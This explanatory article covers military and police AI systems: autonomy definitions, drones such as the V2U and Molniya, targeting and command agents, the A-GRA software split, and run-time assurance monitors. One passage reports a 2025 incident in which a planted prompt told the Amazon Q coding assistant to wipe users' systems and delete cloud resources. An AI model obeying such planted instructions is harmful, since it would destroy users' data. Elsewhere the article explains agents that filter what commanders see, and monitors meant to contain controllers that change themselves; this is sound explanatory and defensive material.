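# Military and police AI systems: how their software is built, limited and assured, and what happens when it can change itself

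## What are military and police AI systems, and what do they decide for themselves?

Military and police AI systems are computer programs, and the machines they run on, that do work for armed forces and police that once required human sight or judgement. They spot vehicles in drone footage, rank incoming missiles by danger, steer aircraft after a radio link fails, match faces against stored photographs and draft reports. Some only give a person information. Others propose a target and wait for approval, and a few can fire with no further human decision. The Pentagon is building more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and the ten that congressional auditors surveyed perform tasks such as identifying battlefield targets and processing surveillance.

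Sellers like the phrase "military-grade", but it means very little for AI because there is no technical standard a model could pass to earn the label. The phrase usually refers to hardware, such as a computer in a sealed case that survives heat, dust and vibration, or a product built to a military specification like MIL-STD-810, a US series of environmental tests. In policing it often refers to equipment that an army once owned, such as the surplus vehicles and rifles that the US Defense Department passes on through its 1033 programme. None of this shows whether the software can distinguish a tank from a tractor. Autonomous weapons also don't need special parts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Russia's V2U, a small attack drone that reportedly picks its own targets, runs on an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few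 hundred dollars and that Nvidia calls consumer-grade.

### Rules, trained models and agents

The oldest software in these systems consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand. A rule for an air-defence battery might mark a radar track as a threat if it moves faster than a set speed and its projected path ends inside the defended circle. An engineer can find that rule in the code and work out beforehand how it will classify a track with any given speed and path.

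Developers train a model by giving it thousands of pictures labelled with the right answers. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match those labels, so nobody has to write down what a truck looks like. *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, a report by the Romanian news site Digi24, gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as categories that a drone's software can learn this way. A model that turns sensor data into labelled objects is called a perception model. For a new camera frame, it might output "truck, 0.87", where the number is a confidence score. Engineers call a model frozen if its parameters stay fixed while the system is in use.

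An agent is a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, that runs in a loop with tools and a memory so it can pursue a goal over many steps. Suppose an officer asks for options to get fuel to a brigade by morning. The agent might query a map database, find that a bridge is down, call a route planner, check whether enough tankers are available for the longer route and write up two plans, all without a scripted order of steps. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a June 2026 statement in which the Pentagon said it was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for its commanders.

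A weapon can find its own targets without any of the newer techniques. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### Who selects the target

That definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive categorizes systems by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

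- An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** also selects and engages by itself, but its design lets a person step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

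The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the human as "out of the loop" with full autonomy, "on the loop" when supervising, and "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and home in at the end, as long as a person decides which of them to hit. Even a missile that locks on only after launch counts as semi-autonomous, provided that crews fire it so that only the targets they selected are likely to be in front of its seeker. That classification is hard to defend if they fire it into a crowded shipping lane, where the seeker could lock on to another ship.

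Some weapons also seem to fit two definitions at once. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected, so a drone that can act alone but whose users hold it back could be called either. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator only supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still approve each engagement. A drone may also be used more autonomously than its manufacturer describes. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but after a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces autonomously. The manufacturer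 disputes this.

### The dispute over the definitions

Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, most autonomous weapons need an extra approval from senior Pentagon officials. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and analysts began to argue over what the new text should cover.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the directive to cover targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, its July 2026 paper, starts from the directive's own test of who selects and engages targets. By that test, it should not matter whether the selection happens inside a drone or in a program at headquarters that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and sends the drone out. But people still think of the drone as the weapon, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so the software that makes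 the lethal choice could escape review. CSIS would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The logic seems right, but it is less clear how much the new definition would change today. CSIS says the software will "soon" do this without an operator, so a program that waits for an officer's approval would fall outside the new definition, as it does the old one. The same analysis also gives a much looser definition that covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which, read literally, includes the software that schedules fuel deliveries.

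Just Security, also in July, argued for keeping the categories and clarifying their boundaries. Its best example is a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A person selected the formation, but not the lone tank that a drone finds behind a barn. If the strike turns out to be unlawful, it is uncertain whether the commander is accountable for it. The directive's glossary explicitly excludes a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, from the definition of a specific target group, but it doesn't cover a group that breaks up after a person has selected it.

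The two positions are closer than they look, because Just Security concedes that it is unclear where planning agents would fit among the existing categories, and that autonomy may come to exist more in a network of weapons than in any single one. They still differ mainly on whether to rewrite the central term now or to add examples and exceptions around it. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from that September, argued that building human control into the machines matters more than any definition.

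The Pentagon's wording does not bind other countries, and there is no agreed international definition. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, more than 120 countries gave themselves two more years to develop proposals, which may be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

### Platforms: missile batteries and drones

Military and police AI systems are easier to understand by the steps in their work than by their labels. The steps are sensing the surroundings, identifying what is there, choosing what to do, acting, and learning from the result. How people and machines divide these steps varies widely between systems.

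Defensive batteries have had the most autonomy for the longest time. The American Patriot missile system and the Phalanx gun on warships both have automatic modes in which radar detects objects, software sorts them by speed, height and path, and the weapon fires unless an operator stops it. People decide when to switch this mode on, then monitor it. The software does not learn from engagements; engineers revise it later. The Department of Defense exempts supervised defences of this type from the senior review if they select only equipment, such as missiles, as targets, not people, and if they protect a site or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators to handle manually.

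With most attack drones, the person does much more. By CSIS's count, a typical strike mission in Ukraine takes three to six people for one drone: a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Mother Jones reports that on many drones in that war, software takes control for the last 500 metres because jamming tends to cut the radio link close to the target. By then the pilot has already chosen the target, and the software keeps the drone aimed at it. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the computer compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to fly at the match. It does not understand the scene as an operator does.

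The key feature of the V2U, a Russian drone, is that it can search for and select targets by itself, according to a statement by Ukraine's military intelligence quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). It has a camera, a rangefinder and a downward-facing laser scanner that may help it follow the terrain, and it flies in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It probably navigates by matching the camera's view to stored photographs of the ground. Early examples carried a mobile-phone modem through which an operator could take over. By September 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had examined three without one, and Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the drone now had no communication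 channel. Beskrestnov warned that it could fly along a road or railway looking for targets, and said that drones had already attacked crowds at a market.

A later case shows that it can be unclear whether a drone is "fully autonomous". On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it to a petrol station. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, drones of this type pick the final target on the approach from the kinds of object they have been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware, this one hit the wall of a block of flats first. The press called the drone fully autonomous. But unlike with a V2U that patrols a road, a person had selected the petrol station, so a lawyer could argue that the software chose only where on the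 target to strike, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

The evidence for all this comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian examiners found no antennas on the Molniya drones, and they could read the stored terrain images and the list of target types because the computers were unencrypted. Reporters saw the modules from two of the drones, but the Times article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with the V2U the closest, but a few pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had also tested its own self-targeting system in occupied Crimea, and Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode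 as early as 2024.

Learning, however, still seems to happen on the ground. According to Digi24, the drone specialist Vadym Kushnikov told the Times that the Zaporizhzhia drone was pre-programmed and had been trained in virtual reality to pursue certain objects. Long War Journal writes that the Russians have started training the V2U to dodge interceptor drones, which probably means that developers are preparing a new version. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a drone rewrites its own model in flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists significant computing power, a large data cloud and long testing among the requirements for this work.

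### Targeting and coordination software

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or actions to a person who formally decides. It has no warhead, but it can affect far more strikes than any single drone.

The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines imagery and intelligence reports, and its perception models mark objects that might be targets. Analysts check the marked objects, an officer chooses which to strike, and a separate crew carries out the strike with a separate weapon. CSIS notes that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026 and used it that year in the war with Iran.

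Volunteers began Ukraine's Delta in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Trained models analyse the live video, and the software helps to tell friend from foe and keeps hundreds of thousands of drones a month from getting in one another's way. Commanders still decide whether to strike. As with Maven, any learning happens when the developers retrain the models and send out a new version.

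People's share of this work may be shrinking. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and it says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. People also have less time to consider each target as machines propose more of them. Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones. In June 2026, however, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets." Phalanx does both, so the statement presumably excludes older, rule-based weapons.

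### Police tools

Police forces use many of the same components, mostly without weapons. They follow separate rules because Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Defense Department.

Police response drones fly to the scene of an emergency call, often arriving before the patrol car. Police in Chula Vista, California, began using them in 2018. On current models, software flies the route and avoids obstacles, and on some it can also keep the camera on a moving person or vehicle. A remote pilot decides whom to watch, and officers decide what to do when they arrive.

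Face-matching software decides little beyond who a person might be. It turns each face into a list of numbers and ranks stored photographs by how close their numbers are to those of the face being searched. An examiner or detective then has to judge whether any of the candidates is the right person. In live use, as with the camera vans of London's Metropolitan Police, the program compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer, who chooses whether to stop someone. The vendor retrains the model, while the police force can usually set how close a match must be to raise an alert.

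Software that drafts police reports selects which details go into them, though it looks like the most harmless of these tools. Axon, a maker of body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn it into the narrative of a police report. The officer corrects and signs the draft, and formally decides everything in it, but has to remember any detail the software left out in order to add it.

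## How is the software of a military AI system built?

The software of an uncrewed armed aircraft is a chain of programs, most of which use the previous program's output. A perception model labels objects in the sensor data. Other programs then track the labelled objects, choose a course of action, check it against the mission's rules, fly the aircraft and release a weapon. Engineers train some of these programs on data and write the others by hand.

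### The layers, from sensor to weapon

A camera produces a grid of brightness values perhaps 30 times a second, and a radar produces echoes, each with a distance and a speed. Hand-written code corrects both for the aircraft's own movement. The perception model then puts a labelled box around each object it recognises. This model is almost always learned, because nobody has managed to write rules for recognising a lorry from every angle and in every light.

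A tracker links the boxes that show the same moving object in successive frames. It predicts where the object should appear next, looks for a box near that place and corrects its estimate of the object's position and speed. Engineers usually write this layer by hand, often with the Kalman filter, a set of formulas from 1960.

The planner chooses what the aircraft should do about the objects in view, and it is the part that differs most between designs. AeroVironment's *AVACORE Datasheet* (2025) describes software in which a mission is a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the program runs through repeatedly. A simple tree might send the aircraft home if fuel is low, make it follow an object if there is one to follow, and otherwise continue the search. Users can load a new tree while the software is running, and plug-ins can supply a different route planner or target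 detector.

Other planners are learned. Centaur, an air combat program, relies on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the result and adjusts its parameters to score higher. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites the claim that Centaur can "learn, in only 24 hours, decades of virtual air combat experience". The drawback is that an engineer cannot trace a learned planner's decision to send the aircraft home to a specific branch, as they could with a behaviour tree.

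Mission rules are hand-written conditions that a plan must meet, such as staying inside an assigned area. Vehicle control turns the plan into movements of the engine and control surfaces, mostly with equations that engineers can analyse on paper. Weapon release, usually the simplest layer, checks that the weapon is ready, the target is in range and a valid command has arrived.

### One detection, followed through every layer

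Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is searching a road for mobile missile launchers. The numbers in this example are invented, but real systems have similar settings.

1. At this range, one pixel of the camera image covers 25 centimetres, so a launcher ten metres long is 40 pixels long. The developers found that their model becomes unreliable below 25 pixels, so the object is large enough to classify.
2. The perception model outputs "missile launcher, 0.81". The threshold is 0.60, so the detection counts.
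3. The tracker confirms an object only if it passes the threshold in four out of five frames. The scores are 0.81, 0.77, 0.52, 0.79 and 0.83, so one frame fails and four pass. The average of those four is 0.80.
4. The planner gives a launcher a value of 100, multiplies it by 0.80 and subtracts 35 for fuel and danger, which leaves 45. Continuing the search would score 30, so the planner chooses to move into position for an attack.
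5. The mission rules require that the target type is on the approved list, that the object is inside the assigned area and that no protected building stands within 500 metres. The nearest one, a clinic, is 620 metres away. The plan passes, and the software sends the operator a picture and a proposed engagement.
6. The plan includes a turn with a radius of 1,800 metres at 150 metres a second. The bank angle φ for a level turn follows from tan φ = v²/(gr), where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and r the radius, and comes to about 52 degrees. The flight software has a limit of 45 degrees, so the aircraft makes a wider turn, with a radius of about 2,300 metres.
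7. The weapon-release software waits for the operator's command. If no command arrives, the weapon stays on the aircraft.

People chose nearly all the deciding numbers in advance, but a trained model produced the scores in steps 2 and 3, and everything afterwards depends on them. If the model mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, the tracker will follow the lorry accurately, the planner will calculate the correct score for a launcher, and the rule check will find launchers on the list. Only the operator examines the picture again, and that helps only if the picture is clear and there is time to look at it.

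The four-out-of-five rule also helps less than it seems to. It removes a glint that lasts for a single frame, but a lorry that looks like a launcher in one frame will probably still look like one in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. The planner also uses the score of 0.80 as an 80% probability, which is justified only if the developers have checked that about 80% of objects with that score are launchers.

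### Keeping flight software separate: the A-GRA standard

The flight software in the example limited the turn without any information about the launcher. Engineers keep such code separate from the mission software because a fault in the flight controls can bring the aircraft down, while a fault in the planner may waste a flight. They therefore check flight code slowly and thoroughly, then change it as little as possible. Mission software has to change whenever the enemy's tactics do. If both were one program, every update for a new tactic could disturb the controls, and engineers would have to show again that the aircraft was safe to fly.

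Even a very small aircraft can run flight control and autonomy on separate hardware. According to UMBC's *Army Research Lab GRAZER A*, a US Army research drone that weighs about 2.5 kilograms has one board for flight control and a separate computer for vision and autonomy.

The US Air Force has made the separation a standard for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The standard is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. It divides the software into two parts and defines the interface between them:

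- Flight autonomy takes off, lands and holds a flight path. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies it.
- Mission autonomy carries out the task, for example by rerouting around a no-fly zone or responding to something unexpected. It can come from a different company.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* describes how mission software and flight software divide the work. When an operator orders a take-off, the mission software passes the order on and the flight software works the controls. The U.S. Air Force's slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) list a smaller impact on airworthiness among the benefits of this division. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the Air Force published the technical standards in July 2026.

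Companies that write mission software get a development kit, and the aircraft manufacturer then has to integrate their software with the aircraft, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. For the YFQ-44A, a jet made by Anduril, engineers did this through simulations and tests with real hardware in the loop, as The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes.

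On 24 February 2026 that jet switched mission software in flight. It flew to a set point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril's own program, Lattice, then repeated the tests before the aircraft landed, according to *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November Hivemind had flown CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range.

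The time the standard saves depends on the task. Open Arsenal's government page, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, says users can swap mission software between aircraft in hours instead of months. In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025), an Air Force colonel says that replacing the operator's interface used to take four months and now takes less than five hours in the laboratory. Shield AI's Ben Bradley said that fitting its software to a new type of aircraft takes weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The shorter times probably apply to aircraft that engineers have already adapted.

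The standard also lets the Air Force buy the two parts separately. The Air Force has contracts with six companies for mission software and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. A supplier will receive the full licence fee only if its software meets its users' needs.

A-GRA protects the aircraft more than it protects people on the ground. New mission software could rank targets badly while leaving the aircraft safe to fly, so proving airworthiness doesn't show that the targets are right. For that, the Air Force relies on the last layer, the human operator. Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon from a CCA, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Before the live shot, testers checked in simulation that the aircraft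 carried out the operator's commands exactly.

### Training the perception model

A perception model's scores depend on the data its developers used and the choices they made. Developers start by collecting images. Armed forces have plenty of video. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that when Project Maven began in 2017, Pentagon analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone footage. Footage of an enemy's newest launcher under camouflage netting in snow is much harder to get, so developers may add simulated images.

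People then draw a box around each object and name it. The developers set some of these pictures aside and train the model on the rest. After each picture, the training procedure changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The developers then use the pictures they set aside to test how the model performs on pictures it was not trained on. This only works if the two sets are separate. If neighbouring frames of the same video end up in both, the results will look far better than they should.

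Next, the developers choose a threshold, which involves a tradeoff between missed launchers and false alarms. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.60 the system finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 0.5% of other vehicles, while at 0.85 it finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%. The aircraft flies over a region with 10,000 vehicles, five of which are launchers.

| Threshold | Launchers found, on average | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
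|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.85 | 3.5 | 5 | 41% |

The stricter setting misses one more launcher but produces 45 fewer false alerts. These shares also depend on how common launchers are among the vehicles in the region. If half of the vehicles were launchers, more than 99% of the alerts would be correct even at a threshold of 0.60. A threshold that works well against an armoured column may therefore be a poor choice over a busy motorway.

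The model also has to fit on the aircraft's computer. Developers can remove parameters that make little difference, train a smaller model to copy the large one's answers, or store each parameter less precisely. A model with 50 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 50 megabytes at 8 bits. The rounding shifts the scores a little, so a launcher that scored 0.61 before might score 0.58 and fall below the threshold. Developers therefore need to test the small version itself and perhaps choose its threshold again.

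The developers then freeze the model, give it a version number and install the same file on every aircraft. Crews bring back recordings, people label them, and the developers train the next version between missions. But the recordings can mislead the developers, because false alerts are easier to find than missed launchers. An operator who rejects a false alert creates a record of the mistake, while a missed launcher goes unrecorded unless somebody watches hours of seemingly uneventful video.

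The Pentagon plans to spread this work over computing centres of three sizes. According to Stanley, national centres will train the largest models on classified data. Regional centres will fine-tune these models, training them further on narrower data such as images of equipment found in the Pacific. Portable units will analyse drone video near the front, even without an outside connection.

### Agents for command staffs

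Most builders of agents for a headquarters start with a general language model that another company has trained, and put conventional software around it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe the parts of a typical system, though they note that one in actual use may look different:

- an operator interface, through which a person gives the task, sees the results and can override the system
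- an orchestrator, which is a control loop that divides the task into steps and calls the model for each one
- the model, which interprets information and chooses the next action
- a memory, with notes from this session and earlier ones, and the documents that the agent can search
- tools, which are the programs, databases and sensor feeds that the agent can call
- sub-agents, which are further copies of the system that each work on part of the task.

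Suppose a commander wants options for taking a port. The orchestrator sends the model a text containing the objective, relevant notes and a list of tools. The model responds with a request to look up fuel stocks. Ordinary code runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a finished plan. In a similar scenario from Richard and colleagues, one sub-agent works on supplies, another on possible strikes and a third on what intelligence to collect, and the orchestrator combines their results.

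Sub-agents often pass on these results in ordinary prose, which makes the system flexible but also lets vague information through. A conventional program that needs a number of litres will stop if the number is missing, but a language model may accept "supplies should be adequate" and base the rest of the plan on it.

The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, uses AI agents for battle management and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The project builds on the Palantir command software that underlies Maven. It also uses technology from Lumbra, a newer company, to orchestrate the agents. The US commands for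 the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project.

An agent can shape a targeting decision well before a commander sees anything, even though the Pentagon promises that commanders will make every such decision. As Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that chooses which sources to search determines what information the commander gets. If it finds eleven possible targets and displays the three it ranks highest, the software has ruled out eight before the commander formally selects one.

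Whether agents are reliable enough for this is disputed. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a small unit of text), so Sikka argues that it will produce made-up answers when a task requires more computation than its tokens allow. This objection is weaker for agents than for a chatbot that answers at once, because an agent can use many more tokens on a hard problem and can leave route calculations to a conventional program.

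The number of agents may be a more practical problem. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and according to the article, governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Stanley put the number of agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, at more than 60,000 in May 2026. Not all of them look for targets. Stanley's examples were agents that search the US legal code and offer guidance on the law of armed conflict.

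### Who writes the code

Developers increasingly also use AI to write the conventional code around these models. At the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, they use OpenAI models on an internal system that keeps weapons data off the open internet. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, the centre's software modernization lead says teams there reject about 70% of the AI-generated code before it reaches production. That suggests people do check the code, but the rate does not show how many faults remain in the 30% they accept.

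The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, encourages the use of AI in software development but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for that code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety.

All other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Before it is added to a program, reviewers must check it for security holes, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs and licensing problems. They must also check automated tests this way, because a model that gets a requirement wrong could write both faulty code and a test that the faulty code passes.

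Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. This record becomes part of the program's evidence package, like the software bill of materials, which lists the program's components. An earlier draft of the instruction called for an "AI bill of materials", according to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*. If a model version repeatedly writes the same flaw, investigators can use these records to find other programs built or tested with it.

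Nobody can review a perception model line by line, because its behaviour comes from millions of parameters. For AI that is part of the finished product, the instruction instead requires measurable performance benchmarks. Teams must confirm that the system meets these benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them during use.

How closely AI-generated changes are reviewed can depend on which functions a programme classes as safety-critical. Flight control clearly qualifies. Code that ranks targets also qualifies if safety includes the people near a target, but a programme concerned mainly with the aircraft could leave it out, and AI-generated changes to that code might then get a lighter review. The instruction also exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, a team may be unable to work out which model wrote which code.

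Frequent changes to mission software will also leave reviewers little time to search for subtle bugs. The officer in charge of the CCA programme wants it to respond to operators "every single day", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Attackers can also exploit the AI tools used to write code. According to War on the Rocks, a defence analysis site, someone inserted a malicious prompt into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with more than 964,000 installations, in July 2025. The prompt directed the AI to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The compromised version was available for two days and did no damage only because the attacker had made a syntax error. The Pentagon's instruction allows only authorized AI tools for its proprietary software and requires that officials be able to audit their use. These rules reduce the risk, but an official product can still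 be compromised, as Amazon Q was.

Another War on the Rocks article proposes a separation similar to the one in A-GRA. Military platforms would have an isolated area where AI-written programs could read live mission data but not change the system it came from. A faulty program there could still mislead a person who trusted its output, but it could not steer an aircraft or fire a weapon. Programs that proved useful would go through the normal integration process.

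## What limits are put on the software, and how do they work?

Limits on military software range from a steel pin in a bomb to a clause in a contract. A hard limit holds no matter what the rest of the software does. A softer one holds only if a sensor reads correctly, a radio link stays open or a trained model recognises what is in front of it. The softest limits, such as contract clauses, hold only if the customer complies with them.

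### Interlocks on weapon release

An interlock is a device that stops a weapon from firing until a separate condition is met. The best-known one on a combat aircraft is the master arm switch. While it is off, the release circuit has no power, so a release command from the mission computer does nothing. Ground crews also leave safety pins in bombs and missiles until shortly before take-off. Inside the weapon, the fuze typically blocks the path from the detonator to the main charge until it detects conditions that only a launch produces, such as hard acceleration.

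An error in a planner or a perception model cannot close an open circuit. But crews have to remove the pins and turn on the switch before any attack, and after that the interlock gives no protection against attacking the wrong target. On an uncrewed aircraft, the switch may be a software setting that an operator changes by radio, in which case it is only as reliable as the code around it. To get the protection of a physical switch, engineers need a separate circuit that the mission computer cannot operate.

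### Geofences and time limits

A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates. Software compares the aircraft's estimated position with it many times a second, and turns the aircraft back or blocks weapon release when the boundary is too close. A time limit uses a clock instead. For example, a drone may be allowed to attack only between 14:00 and 14:20, and must then return, land or disable itself. Time limits matter because a commander's information goes out of date. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h can be 20 kilometres away after 20 minutes. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to finish engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or get further input from the operator.

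A false position or clock reading defeats both limits. An aircraft also cannot stop at a fence, so engineers have to work out the last moment at which it can still turn back without crossing it, and guarantee that the aircraft turns back by then, whatever the planner has chosen.

### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance is the standard way to enforce such limits. A simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller and takes over before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the method by distinguishing states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car moving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit it yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking the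 rule.

The most common design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- The complex controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, a planner or a human pilot.
- The backup controller does one simple thing that engineers have verified, such as braking to a hover. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so its backup may fly a circle in a clear area.
- The switching rule decides which of the two commands reaches the motors.

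*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as an equation. In simplified notation it is:

u = p if F(x, p) ∈ S, otherwise u = b

Here x is the vehicle's current state (its position and speed, for example), p is the command the complex controller proposes, b is the backup's command, and u is the command the vehicle carries out. F(x, p) is the predicted state one time step later if the vehicle carries out p. S is the safe set, the set of all states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely.

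The guarantee can be proved one step at a time. Suppose the vehicle is in S now. If p would keep it in S, the monitor lets p through, and the backup will still work at the next step. If p would take it out of S, the monitor switches to the backup, which keeps it in S by the definition of S. Either way the vehicle is in S one step later, and the same argument applies to every step after that.

Engineers can calculate S in advance, but this becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. Alternatively, the vehicle's computer can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre and switch to it when the simulation shows that the manoeuvre is about to stop working. This needs less preparation, but the simulation gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

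The argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't need to verify the monitor again when somebody changes that controller. This independence is probably the most useful property a limit can have if software can modify itself. A planner could rewrite itself completely and still not cross the fence, provided that it cannot alter the monitor, the backup or the position data that they use. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller, even with a monitor in place.

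### A drone at a fence

Suppose a drone flies straight at a geofence at 20 m/s. It can brake at 4 m/s², but braking starts half a second after the monitor triggers it.

- During the delay it covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m.
- Braking takes v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m, where v is the speed and a the deceleration.
- It therefore needs 60 m to stop.

The monitor must act at least 60 m inside the fence. If it checks ten times a second, the drone can travel another 2 m between checks, so the practical minimum is 62 m, before any allowance for a tailwind. A slower drone needs much less room, only 17.5 m at 10 m/s, so a good monitor calculates the margin continuously and lets a slow drone fly closer to the edge.

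### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor doesn't intervene until the last moment, when it overrides the controller completely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections that start earlier. It is a formula that measures how far the vehicle is from danger, together with a limit on how fast that measure may shrink. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a way to build controllers that keep a system inside a chosen set.

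The method starts from an equation of motion, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. At every state in the safe set, there must be at least one available command u for which

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the state of the vehicle, and ẋ is the rate at which it changes.
- f(x) is the part of that change that happens without any command, such as drifting onward at the present speed.
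- g(x) describes how strongly a command affects each part of the state.
- u is the command, which must be within what the motors can do.
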